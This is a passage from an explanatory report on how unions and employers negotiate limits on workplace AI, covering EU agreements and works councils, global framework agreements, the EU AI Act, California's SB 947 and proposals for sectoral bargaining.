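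Striking across borders is difficult too. British law, for example, protects strikers only when the dispute is with their own employer, and a multinational's foreign subsidiary normally counts as a different employer. The European Union has no common strike law, because its treaties exclude the right to strike from its main powers over working conditions.

Most transnational agreements are not legally binding, though at least one global agreement on AI allows for court action. Luciano Malvolti wrote more broadly that transnational negotiations do not produce a legally binding agreement at any level, in *Anthropocentric approach to AI*, a presentation he gave as a vice-president of the finance union federation UNI Europa Finance.

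### A European agreement without penalties

The broadest text is the European framework agreement on digitalisation, which the European social partners (2020) concluded on 22 June 2020. "Social partners" is the EU's term for organisations that represent workers and employers. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed it for workers, and BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP signed it for private and public employers. The agreement applies to every sector in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

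Its central principle on AI is that humans should stay in control. Employers should also check AI systems for possible harm, keep them free from unfair bias and make them explainable. Under its "measures to be considered", which fall short of rights, affected workers could contest a decision or ask for a person to step in when an employer uses AI in hiring, evaluation, promotion or dismissal.

National unions and employers' associations had three years to put the agreement into practice "where necessary", and had to report on their progress each year. If a country had done nothing after four years, the European organisations would work with its unions and employers to find "the best way forward". The agreement provides for no fines or court hearings. Its commitments fall on the signatories' member organisations, so a company that ignores the human-control principle is not breaking a commitment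 it made itself.

Even the duty to report proved hard to enforce. Battista (2024), in *The European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation*, notes that an ETUC guide describes implementation as binding on member organisations. Yet France, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia were missing from the first two progress reports, and Germany and Sweden were missing from the second. Battista considers this a serious failure because the agreement relies on countries copying one another, which they cannot do if the largest ones do not describe what they have tried. However, Germany and Italy each contributed several pages to the third report, *Implementation of the ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe Framework agreement on Digitalisation* (2023).

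Some of the activity in that report has little to do with limits. Austria's entry on AI describes events, research and a handbook. Belgium reported 29 agreements for sectors or parts of sectors, and 340 for companies, on workers' right to disconnect outside working hours. But Belgium had made such arrangements compulsory for companies with at least 20 employees if their sector had none. It had no similar new requirement on AI, and its National Labour Council reported only that it would soon begin to consider AI's effects on work. The difference suggests that the domestic requirement did more than the European agreement to produce the arrangements on disconnecting.

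In *Re: The Future of Work*, the labour law scholar David Mangan welcomed the agreement but objected that it only offers a process. One advantage of a process is that negotiators in about 30 countries with very different bargaining systems can all use it. Eurofound credits the agreement with inspiring national developments but does not try to measure how many would have happened anyway.

#### Turning an agreement into law

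European unions and employers can jointly ask the European Commission to propose their agreement as EU law, which would give it the force that the 2020 text lacks. But the Commission may refuse, as it did with an agreement between unions and employers in central government on rights to information and consultation. The European Federation of Public Service Unions (EPSU) took the Commission to court over that refusal.

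EPSU lost twice. The EU's General Court held that the Commission can decide whether to make such agreements binding, according to CESI's *EU Court of Justice rules against equal information and consultation rights*. The Court of Justice later rejected EPSU's appeal, a decision that the European Transport Workers' Federation condemned in *European Commission must protect social dialogue, not undermine it!*

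In 2022, the same central-government negotiators, TUNED and EUPAE, reached an agreement on digitalisation with sections on AI, outsourcing and job protection. In *A digital leap for central government workers*, EPSU's general secretary, Jan Willem Goudriaan, called it a "beacon of hope" after a proposed cross-sector agreement on telework was rejected. Employers can therefore decline to sign an AI rule they dislike, and even if they sign, the Commission can decline to propose it as law.

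### Declarations for insurers and banks

Unions and employers in finance have written more detailed texts. The European social partners in insurance signed a *Joint declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and those in banking signed a *Joint Declaration on Employment Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). UNI Europa Finance signed both on behalf of workers. The table compares the two declarations with the 2020 agreement.

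| Subject | All sectors, 2020 | Insurance, 2021 | Banking, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions about staff | Workers can ask for a person to step in or contest the decision | People affected should be able to challenge the result | No significant decision should rest solely on software, and employees can appeal |
| Monitoring | Employers should collect data only for a clear purpose | Employers should follow data protection law | Monitoring should be limited and proportionate, and a person should decide how to use the tools |
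| Sale of workers' data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No sale unless all parties consent |
| Jobs | Employers should try to avoid losses, partly by redesigning jobs | Companies are encouraged to help displaced employees plan careers | Employers and unions should give retraining priority |

The banking declaration is generally the most specific text. Its rule on selling workers' data is also stricter in one respect than Hollywood's rules on replicas. An actor can individually agree to let a studio copy her, but an employee's consent is not enough to allow the sale of workers' data. Otherwise, a bank could ask for consent in every employment contract, and few applicants would refuse.

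The insurance declaration leaves open the harder question of whether employees will take instructions from algorithms, calling it "a major point for discussion". Five years later, the sector's negotiators returned to technology in a *Joint Declaration on attractiveness of insurance sector* (2026), in which they "invite" employers to keep up a regular dialogue with staff representatives.

These texts can still help a union that has to negotiate at home. In EBF's *European Social Partners for the Banking Sector Sign New Joint Declaration* (2024), Maureen Hick, UNI Europa Finance's director, described the banking declaration as a tool for negotiating collective agreements. In Belgium, for example, the 2024 bank and insurance clauses drew on the two declarations. An annex to the insurance declaration had suggested amending Belgium's Agreement No. 39 to require that new technology improve working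 conditions without disproportionate job losses, but the clauses Eurofound describes do not go that far.

Negotiators in Spain and Brussels may also have borrowed wording from one another. The banking declaration opposes decisions based solely on "automated variables", an unusual phrase that also appears in Spain's agreement for credit companies. The declaration does not name a source for the phrase.

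The banking negotiators promised a full evaluation towards the end of their 2025–26 work programme. That evaluation should help show whether banks outside Belgium have used the text.

### European works councils

Since 1994, EU law has allowed employees of large multinationals to set up European works councils, which bring together representatives from several countries. About 1,000 companies, with 16.6 million EU employees in total, have such a council or a similar body, according to the European Parliament's *Deal to improve worker consultation on transnational matters*. These councils can give an opinion on monitoring software, but management may ignore it, and they lack the veto that German works councils have.

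The council also has a say only on "transnational" matters, and AI projects often start in one country. A French bank, for example, might test a program in Lisbon that scores job applicants, and plan to use it in Warsaw if the test goes well. Management could describe the test as a Portuguese matter and consult the European council only once the program worked, when staff would have less chance of changing it.

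A revised directive should make that harder. According to the German employment law firm Kliemt (2025), it extends consultation to measures in one country that can reasonably be expected to affect employees in another. The firm expects "endless discussions" about what this means. EU governments gave the directive final approval on 27 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively approves new operating rules for European works councils*, 2025), but member states still have to write it into national law.

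Some councils have already taken up AI. The insurer If has a European works council agreement that promotes openness about how the company uses data. IndustriAll Europe (2024), a federation of manufacturing unions, has published guidance for council members whose companies are introducing AI.

### One company, many countries

Global framework agreements reach beyond Europe. A multinational typically signs one with a global union federation and promises to respect certain standards wherever it operates. Several now mention AI:

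- BNP Paribas has an agreement with the service-sector federation UNI that covers 183,000 workers in 63 countries, according to UNI Global Union's *New global agreement with BNP Paribas brings advances on telework, labour rights* (2024). BNP Paribas describes its aim as using generative AI in a "secure and ethical manner".
- Crédit Agricole's agreement with UNI calls for preventing and reducing harm from AI and surveillance tools, according to IOE's *Crédit Agricole signs a new global agreement with UNI Global Union*.
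- The energy company EDF added a section on digital transformation, including AI, to its agreement for 2025–2030, as IndustriALL's *EDF Global Framework Agreement renews with stronger worker protections* reports.

The chemical company Syensqo's more detailed *Global Framework Agreement on Digital Transformation & Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers all the company's employees worldwide. The workers' signatory was the secretary of the European works council, who also coordinates a global forum of employee representatives, rather than a union federation.

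Syensqo promises to show planned AI projects to a works council committee at least every quarter, before introducing them. A significant project also requires consultation at the level it affects, from a single site to the whole group. The company must assess effects on workload, surveillance and the number of jobs. A person must always oversee decisions that involve AI. Training should normally take place during working hours. Syensqo also promises not to monitor the digital activity of union and employee representatives who use company systems for that role.

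The company treats redundancies as "the very last resort" in a restructuring. This is weaker than the job guarantees some American unions have won, because management can still decide that no alternatives remain.

Suppose Syensqo introduces software that schedules shifts at a Brazilian plant without anyone checking the results. Local managers and unions would first try to settle the dispute, together with the agreement's signatories. If they failed, the signatories could call in a third party, and after that a court "may intervene". Belgian law governs the agreement. This gives it more force than the European declarations, but it is unclear whether a Brazilian employee could sue or would have to rely on the signatories. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

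Syensqo's text contains some evidence that AI terms can spread between industries. Its sentence on keeping humans at the centre "with full respect for the human-in-control principle" almost exactly matches one in the banking declaration signed eight months earlier. The drafters may have copied it or used a common source. The shared sentence states a principle rather than a ban. Syensqo's former parent, Solvay, later added AI to its own global digital agreement in December 2025, according to mind's *Solvay’s global digitalisation agreement incorporates issue of AI*.

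The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which unions and employers sit alongside governments, has also addressed AI in manufacturing. Digital Watch's *ILO sets first global framework for AI use in manufacturing sector* reports that the industry employs nearly 500 million people. According to IndustriALL, the negotiators concluded that employers should inform, involve and consult workers in good time about AI likely to affect them. These conclusions are guidance, whereas an ILO convention is a treaty that governments can ratify.

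### Hollywood's wording abroad

The clearest link between Hollywood's agreements and a foreign one is in British Columbia, where the film crews' union, IATSE Local 891, took some of its AI wording from other IATSE locals' 2023 contracts rather than from the writers' or actors' contracts. IATSE's terms on consultation and liability suit technicians better than rules on screen credits or replicas would.

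IATSE had an unusual advantage because it has locals in both the United States and Canada, and American studios do much of their filming in Canada. Negotiators could ask employers to accept terms that some already knew. Crystal Braunwarth, who represents Local 891, told Phan Nay that she hopes other unions will use the contract as an example, but unions outside film bargain with different employers.

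Other unions can copy Hollywood's wording from a database. The Digital Bargaining Hub, launched in 2023 by Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions, began with about 140 contract clauses and had more than 500 by 2024. OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements* uses the American writers' AI clause to illustrate how the hub works. Government translators could adapt the rule that a writer who revises an AI draft earns the full fee for a first draft. A clause's appearance in the hub does not show that other unions have used it.

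### Moving the work or the software

Moving an AI system abroad would rarely free a company from a negotiated limit, because most AI clauses govern how an employer treats its staff, wherever the computers are. If a German insurer scores its claims handlers with software that runs in Oregon, its works council still has a say. But moving the software could make breaches harder to investigate, particularly if a foreign supplier holds the records.

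Which company uses an AI system can matter more than which country it is used in. The American writers' agreement requires studios to notify the union about AI training, but this does not cover licences to sister companies. A studio could therefore license scripts to an overseas affiliate for training without telling the union.

Moving the work itself is the greater threat. Whether it pays depends on more than the limit:

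the company gains by moving if wage savings + cost of the limit > cost of moving

In an invented example, a bank could save €900,000 a year in wages by moving a call centre abroad but would lose €1 million a year through severance, training and worse service, so it has no reason to move. A notice clause that costs it €20,000 a year would not change that, but a chatbot ban that costs it €300,000 would. This illustrates why weak clauses are less likely than strong ones to prompt relocation, and why an expensive limit is easiest to keep where the work cannot move. At the port of New York, for example, shipping lines can divert some cargo, but somebody still has to check containers at the gates.

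A bank's promise of no layoffs "because of AI" may not protect its call-centre staff. The bank could dismiss them because it was moving the work abroad, then automate the work at the new site. An American union could cite *Fibreboard* to argue that the bank must bargain before replacing its staff with cheaper workers elsewhere. That argument might delay the move or win severance, but it would not extend the promise to the new country.

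A global agreement offers more protection because work moved from one Syensqo site to another stays under the same terms. Outsourcing weakens that protection. Syensqo requires outside systems and processes to meet its policies on privacy, data and responsible AI, but the agreement's promises on training and redundancies do not cover a contractor's employees.

### Data workers in Kenya and the Philippines

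Much of the work behind AI is already done at contractors. Data annotators label images and rate chatbots' answers so models can learn from them, and content moderators review violent or abusive material. In an interview with WageIndicator, Birte Dedden of UNI Europa and Oliver Philipp of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung said such workers in Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere are organising over risks to their health and safety.

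Suppose a film studio uses a video generator trained on footage that annotators in Nairobi labelled. The studio has contractual obligations to its actors but none to the annotators, who work for a contractor hired by the AI developer. It could honour its contract with an American actor by paying her a fee for her replica, while a moderator who screened disturbing footage for the same system gets no counselling.

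Data annotators could form a union and bargain with the contractor that hires them, but the contractor may have little to offer if its client sets the price and deadlines. If the union wins higher pay or longer breaks, the client can send the next batch of data to another country without having to close an office.

Some pressure could come from the companies that buy AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, more than 70 employers signed a pledge that includes better labour standards in the AI supply chain, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). An annotator could not take a breach of that pledge to arbitration. French law may offer more, because it requires very large companies to plan how to prevent serious human-rights abuses in their own operations and by their suppliers. UNI's agreement with BNP Paribas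 makes UNI a key partner in the bank's plan, so the federation could ask the bank who labels the data for its AI and under what conditions.

The clothing industry provides a stronger precedent. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, international brands signed a legally binding safety agreement with UNI and IndustriALL that covered their suppliers' factories. A similar agreement for AI would have to bind the developers that commission the data work, and enough of them that contractors could improve conditions without losing business.

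## How do collective agreements and AI statutes affect each other?

AI laws usually leave unions free to negotiate stronger limits, and some give them information they can use in negotiations. Terms that unions have won can also become law for everyone, as happened with digital replicas in California and New York. Legislators differ most over whether an agreement can go below the legal minimum. EU data protection law does not allow this, while California's 2026 law on automated dismissals lets a union waive the rights that the law gives workers.

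### Minimum rights in the European Union

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. At work, these include AI that screens job applicants, influences promotions or dismissals, evaluates performance, or assigns tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

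This rule requires the employer to give notice but not to consult anyone. But it carries heavier penalties than most notice clauses in contracts. A company that fails in its duties as the user of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 2(11) of the EU AI Act lets governments keep or pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does, and encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. Without it, an employer might have argued that the Act left no room for stricter national rules, such as German works councils' veto over monitoring.

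Employers do not have to give the notice yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, 16 months later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duty would have applied, according to Cooley, another law firm.

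The Act also has a grace period, which may exempt products on the market by the new date until their design changes significantly. An employer that buys one of these products might therefore not have to give notice under the Act even in 2028. A union could close both gaps by negotiating a clause that requires notice of every AI tool from the day the agreement starts.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An app like the one at Heineken's subsidiary Partesa, which responded to drivers' emotional state, might now have to qualify for the safety exception, regardless of what the unions agreed in 2018.

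#### Delivery apps and Spain's Riders Law

People who work through apps have stronger rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also give workers' representatives information about their automated systems, and larger platforms must pay for an expert to help the representatives understand it.

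The directive also requires platforms to let workers contact each other and their representatives privately. The Danish union 3F negotiated a similar channel, called a "digital clubhouse", for Hilfr's cleaners. Unions elsewhere in the EU may no longer need to bargain for one. But the directive covers only platform work, so its requirements don't apply to a supermarket that schedules its cashiers by algorithm.

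Despite its name, Spain's Riders Law also covers supermarkets, so a supermarket's elected staff representatives could ask how its scheduling software works. Suppose they learn that the software gives the best shifts to cashiers who accept last-minute changes, which would tend to disadvantage parents of young children. The law entitles the representatives to this information, but they would have to negotiate to change how the software assigns shifts.

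The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects consultation, collective bargaining and fair working conditions. But *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* explains that the Charter binds EU institutions, and governments when they implement EU law. It doesn't give workers a direct claim against every decision their employers make.

### When a law overrides an agreement

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets governments, unions and works councils write more specific rules for employees' data. In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that a works council agreement must still meet the regulation's general requirements, including that any use of data be necessary, and that judges may fully review whether it does. In that case, a German employee had sued his employer for sending personnel data to its American parent company while testing cloud software,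 which was covered by a works council agreement.

A works council therefore cannot accept constant location tracking in return for longer breaks if the company doesn't need the tracking. This limit protects employees from a weak or careless council. It also means an employer can negotiate for months and still lose in court, which makes a signed agreement less valuable to the employer.

#### The push to override American state laws

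The U.S. federal government has few rules specific to AI at work, and several proposals in 2026 would have preempted, or overridden, the states' rules. The White House urged Congress to overturn state AI regulations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026). In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

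None of these seemed likely to become law quickly. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass little on AI before the November elections.

The wording of the House draft would matter a great deal for workers. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the draft as covering state laws "related to AI development". A state rule about how OpenAI tests a model clearly concerns development, but one about how a warehouse uses software to dismiss people concerns use, so it might not be pre-empted.

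Federal preemption of state AI laws would probably not affect union contracts, because it cancels state laws and a contract is a private promise. Private-sector unions also enforce their contracts under federal labour law, not state AI law. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995). Congress had barred states from regulating airlines' prices and services, and customers sued American Airlines for changing its frequent-flyer scheme. The Court rejected their claims under Illinois consumer law but let them sue for breach of contract, since the airline had made the promises itself. By the same reasoning, a film studio would still owe an actor the agreed fee for her digital replica.

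Some contracts could still lose force if Congress overrides state AI laws. A clause that only promises the employer will obey a state's AI law might have no effect once that law is void, so a union would be safer writing the law's requirements into the contract. Public employees are more exposed because most of them get their bargaining rights from state law. If a state required its agencies to bargain over AI, an agency might argue that the requirement was itself an AI law that Congress had overridden.

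Preemption would also weaken unions' starting position, since they would have to bargain for protections that state law now provides. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* opposes halting state laws for this reason and urges unions to negotiate their own limits on AI and to organise where few workers have a union. Bloomberg Law found that unions were already prioritising contract terms on mass layoffs and surveillance.

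### From the actors' contract to state law

In September 2024, California enacted AB 2602, which extends some terms of SAG-AFTRA's contract with the studios to people who have no union. The law covers contract clauses in which someone signs away the right to use her digital replica for work she would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses and she had neither a lawyer negotiating for her nor a union contract that deals with replicas. The SAG-AFTRA contract, signed less than a year before the law was enacted, contains the same phrase. New York adopted a similar rule, and both laws took effect in January 2025.

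These laws protect people the contract doesn't cover, such as non-union audiobook narrators, but they include only some of the protections the actors won. The contract requires a studio to pay a film actor for each day of work her replica saves, while the laws allow a narrator to sell hers for $50 if the clause is clear.

The studios had already accepted similar terms, so the laws added little to their obligations. The laws also applied some of the same conditions to non-union competitors. That probably made replicas unusually easy to legislate on. In 2026, California also passed a law on Hollywood's other big concern, synthetic performers, but it is weaker than the actors' contract. The contract requires a studio to justify using a synthetic performer. According to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), the new law requires companies to label AI-generated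 performers.

California passed several other AI laws in September 2026 that resemble contract terms, though it isn't clear that legislators copied them. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored many of these laws, lists one that bans replacing California State University faculty with AI. The union at the City University of New York had won a comparable rule requiring a human instructor for every course. Another law bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions.

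That ban may help the Kaiser Permanente nurses who fought a tool that rated their empathy. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls there, said she had struggled with the technology because she has a hoarse voice (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). If Kaiser brought the tool back, it might argue that scoring a nurse's tone doesn't amount to inferring what she feels. If the law covers such tools, it will also protect call-centre agents who have no union.

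### California's second attempt at a general law

A law for every workplace proved harder to enact than one for actors. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have restricted the use of automated systems in discipline and dismissal and required employers to tell workers in advance about automated decision systems. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first of its kind in the country, according to HR Dive.

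Newsom objected to what he called "unfocused notification requirements". Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, says the bill would have covered even basic scheduling software. The objection has some merit, because if a café has to send a formal notice about every digital rota, its staff may stop reading the notices, including the one about software that recommends whom to fire. But a narrower bill could still have required advance notice for that software.

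McNerney then introduced SB 947, which dropped the advance notice requirement. It passed the Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the result and must tell the employee in writing that it did so.

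Legislators weakened the bill considerably over the summer. The table compares the signed law with the June version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

| Subject | June version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has rights | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Checking the system's result | An independent investigation by a person | A person corroborates it, possibly with the system's own data |
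| The worker's data | A copy of up to 12 months of data | A description of the data |
| Predicting behaviour | Not allowed as a basis for employment decisions | Not allowed as a way to punish people for using their legal rights |

The change to the check may matter most. Suppose a warehouse's software wrongly records a picker as idle for 40 minutes because her scanner lost its connection. An independent investigator would probably talk to her. Under the signed law, a manager could see 40 minutes without a scan in the same log and confirm the dismissal.

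The penalty is only $500 per violation, although CDF Labor Law (2026), another law firm that represents employers, notes that remedies can include reinstatement. The law does help workers with proof. Once an enforcement official shows that an employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove that it either did not mainly rely on the system or followed the rules.

#### Why the governor signed

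Newsom is likely to run for president, and union leaders had told him that their support would depend partly on how he acted on nine AI bills. According to Johnson, he signed seven and vetoed two, both on health care. He may have changed his mind because SB 947 was narrower than SB 7, but the unions' political influence probably helped too. Unions can sometimes win through legislation what they could not win from each employer. Employers also had influence. The California Chamber of Commerce led a broad coalition against SB 947, and employers may be partly responsible for the summer's changes.

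#### A legal minimum that a union can waive

SB 947 does not apply to workers whose collective agreement explicitly waives it, sets their pay and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". SB 7 had a similar clause. SB 947 doesn't require the agreement's protection to be as strong as its own.

Employers cannot use this exemption without a union's signature, so it gives the union something to trade. A union might accept less paperwork after each dismissal in return for a joint committee that reviews the software before the employer introduces it. That could be a good exchange for most workers, because the committee might prevent bad dismissals that the paperwork would only explain afterwards.

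The harm would fall on workers who are dismissed anyway. A picker with a bad back, whom the software keeps flagging as slow, might lose a legal right so that her colleagues can have a committee. A weak union could also waive the right and get very little in return. The EU's approach avoids these risks for data protection, but it prevents unions from trading a right that does little in their workplace for something more useful.

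### Laws that would make unions stronger

Legislators can also help unions win their own limits on AI. SB 951, one of California's new laws, may do so indirectly by requiring employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI. Unions with job guarantees often have to prove that AI caused a layoff. An employer that has already attributed a layoff to AI to comply with SB 951 would find it hard to blame falling demand before an arbitrator. Employers could respond by describing their layoffs more vaguely.

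Most proposals concern the right to organise. The best known is the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, or PRO Act, which Republicans in Congress have repeatedly blocked. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, the act would ban "captive audience" meetings, where employers require staff to hear their views on unions, and introduce civil penalties for companies and officers that break labour law. If a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract, arbitrators could eventually set one.

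*Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders dated 30 November 2026, presents bills like the PRO Act as AI policy. They argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection from displacement. The Economic Policy Institute published the brief with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, so its support for stronger unions is to be expected.

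The PRO Act would help more workers form unions, but it wouldn't settle whether an employer must bargain before replacing them with AI. The institute's earlier report, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, suggested that Congress also clarify the right to bargain about AI. The PRO Act would matter more to an unorganised insurance clerk, but the clarification might be more useful to claims handlers who already have a union.

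AI also affects union organising. Equitable Growth cites surveys in which union organisers reported that employers used automated management and surveillance tools against the union in 14% of private-sector union elections in 1999–2003 and 32% in 2016–2021. The California Assembly committee describes a product, Perceptryx, that assigns a "Union Vulnerability Index" to groups of employees or locations. SB 947 bars an employer from using a system to predict that someone will exercise a legal right and then punishing them for it. But it may not stop a company from finding its most pro-union warehouse and holding captive audience meetings there.

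#### Bargaining across an industry

The PRO Act does not include sectoral bargaining. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* (2026), Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, proposes a smaller step. Unions could ask to bargain with several employers at once, and the National Labor Relations Board would have to agree unless an employer showed that this was impossible. At present, employers can refuse. If hotel unions in one city used this power, they might win a single rule on scheduling software for every unionised hotel there, so none of them would lose business to another that had refused it.

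States cannot easily create such systems for most private-sector workers, because federal labour law overrides state laws on union rights. In a November 2026 Roosevelt Institute brief, *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, Patrick Oakford calls on Congress to lift that restriction for multi-employer bargaining over AI. Rhinehart had warned in September against loosening the restriction in general. The restriction has also stopped anti-union states from passing laws that weaken unions, and Republicans fully control more state governments than Democrats do.

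Oakford's proposal is narrower than the one Rhinehart criticised, since it covers only AI and related technologies. Rhinehart's objection still partly applies, because a state hostile to unions might use even that exception to ban multi-employer limits on AI. Unions want federal law to stop overriding strong state AI rules, but many of them also rely on it to override hostile state labour rules.

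Massachusetts, California and Illinois have got around the problem by passing sectoral bargaining laws for rideshare drivers, whom federal labour law does not currently treat as employees. Rhinehart sees these laws as a test of whether drivers will join a union even if they get the negotiated terms without joining. The drivers may also be among the first Americans to bargain over an algorithm across a whole industry, because an app determines which rides they are offered and often what they earn.

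#### Standards boards

A state can also set up a wage board, sometimes called an industry standards board, where members from business, unions and government recommend pay and other minimum standards for an industry. A board for warehousing could, for example, recommend that every warehouse publish shifts two weeks ahead, whether software or a manager draws them up. The rule would cover workers who had never voted for a union if the state adopted it.

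Rhinehart considers these boards useful but no substitute for unions. A board can set the two-week rule, but it has no presence in the warehouse when a manager ignores the rule. Workers on a board also can't strike for a better recommendation, and a new governor may appoint members who prefer weaker standards.

#### The employers' case

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce oppose the PRO Act. They argue that employers should be free to put their case to staff before a union vote, that stricter rules on independent contractors would hurt people who prefer to work for themselves, and that franchise owners could lose control of their businesses. They also object to letting arbitrators write a first contract.

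The last objection seems strongest for AI. An arbitrator might ban a tool without understanding how the company uses it, and under the PRO Act the ban would bind the employer for two years. But arbitrators tend to be cautious about new terms. In August 2026, the Ontario board that sets hospital contracts rejected even a clause requiring notice of AI. Unions may therefore have as much reason as employers to be disappointed by arbitrated AI terms.

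Multi-employer bargaining and standards boards could also burden small firms, as critics worry extension would. A board could exempt small employers, but their workers would then lose the protection. Employers also argue that a single rule prevents companies from learning which uses of AI work best. A rule requiring notice or human review would leave much more room to experiment than a ban.

### One scheduling tool in three warehouses

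In Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey for Equitable Growth, 34% of American workers said that automated systems assigned their schedules. Suppose that in October 2027 a logistics company introduces the same AI scheduling tool in Zaragoza, Leipzig and Fresno. The tool sets each picker's shifts and target speed, and flags pickers who are too slow for the job as candidates for dismissal. At that point the EU AI Act's notice rule does not yet apply, but California's SB 947 does.

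| Issue | Zaragoza, Spain | Leipzig, Germany | Fresno, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the tool | Law, if staff have elected representatives | Law, if there is a works council | Some from law, the rest from an agreement |
| Shift times | Mostly an agreement, within legal limits on working time | Law gives the works council a veto, and its agreement sets the rules | Mostly an agreement |
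| Target speed | Law requires an explanation, and an agreement can change the target | Law gives the council a veto over recording individual speeds | Law protects breaks, and an agreement can lower the target |
| Dismissal of a slow picker | Law restricts fully automated decisions, and she can go to court | Law requires the employer to hear the works council first | Law requires a person to corroborate, and an agreement usually requires just cause |

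In Zaragoza, the representatives can ask which factors decide who works on Saturdays. If the tool gives most Saturdays to the newest staff, they can object, but the Riders Law doesn't let them block it. They would need a clause in the company or sector agreement, perhaps one that rotates weekend shifts.

The Leipzig works council has much more power because German law requires its consent to shift start and end times and to the monitoring. It could accept the tool on condition that nobody works more than two Saturdays a month and that the company deletes individual speed records after a week. The agreement would set these limits, but the law would let the council insist on negotiating them.

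According to the California Senate's *SB 947*, state law already requires employers in Fresno to give each worker a written description of her quotas, and it bans quotas that leave no time for meals, rest or the toilet. State privacy rules on automated decisions may also require some notice of the tool. SB 947 protects a picker when the company wants to discipline or dismiss her, but it has little effect on her shifts.

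If the Fresno pickers have a union, the company has to bargain with it over the monitoring, and the union could offer to waive SB 947 in return for two weeks' notice of shifts and a lower target speed. That might suit pickers who care more about predictable shifts than about getting a written explanation if they are fired. The works council in Leipzig could ask for the same terms, but it could not give up the pickers' data protection rights in exchange.

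## Does bargaining reduce automation or change its terms?

Bargaining seems to change the terms of automation more than the amount. Most recent studies find that workplaces with worker representatives use about as much new technology as others, or slightly more. When German factories with works councils install robots, they keep and retrain more of their existing workers, but they also hire fewer new ones. Most of this research covers robots and older software, and it rarely tests a negotiated limit directly, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of AI clauses.

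### What a limit costs the employer

In a simple model, a firm automates a task if

cost of AI + negotiated charge < cost of labour

Suppose a task costs a firm €100 in labour and AI can do it equally well for €40. The table shows what the firm does under four kinds of agreement, and what changes if the price of AI later falls to €10. The charge is whatever an agreement makes the firm pay for automating, such as a fee or the cost of retraining.

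| Agreement | AI costs €40 | AI costs €10 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Automates and saves €60 | Automates and saves €90 |
| Charge of €20 | Automates and saves €40 | Automates and saves €70 |
| Charge of €60 | Breaks even | Automates and saves €30 |
| Ban | Keeps the worker and forgoes €60 | Keeps the worker and forgoes €90 |

At the AI's original price, a charge of €20 doesn't save the job, but it gives workers a third of the firm's saving. A charge of €60 takes the whole saving, so even minor trouble installing the AI would make the firm keep the worker. When AI gets cheaper, the same €60 charge no longer stops the firm from replacing the worker.

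A charge on automation discourages it for longer if the charge is tied to wages. The fee for an actor's digital replica is tied to her basic pay, so cheaper AI alone can't make the replica cost less than that pay. A one-off payment, such as the severance for Las Vegas casino workers, has the shortest effect because the savings from automation soon cover it.

A ban protects the job however cheap AI becomes, but as AI gets cheaper, the employer has more to gain from removing the ban. At first the employer would gain by paying up to €60 to end the ban, and later up to €90. It might also refuse to renew the ban or ask the government to step in.

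### Two limits that did not last

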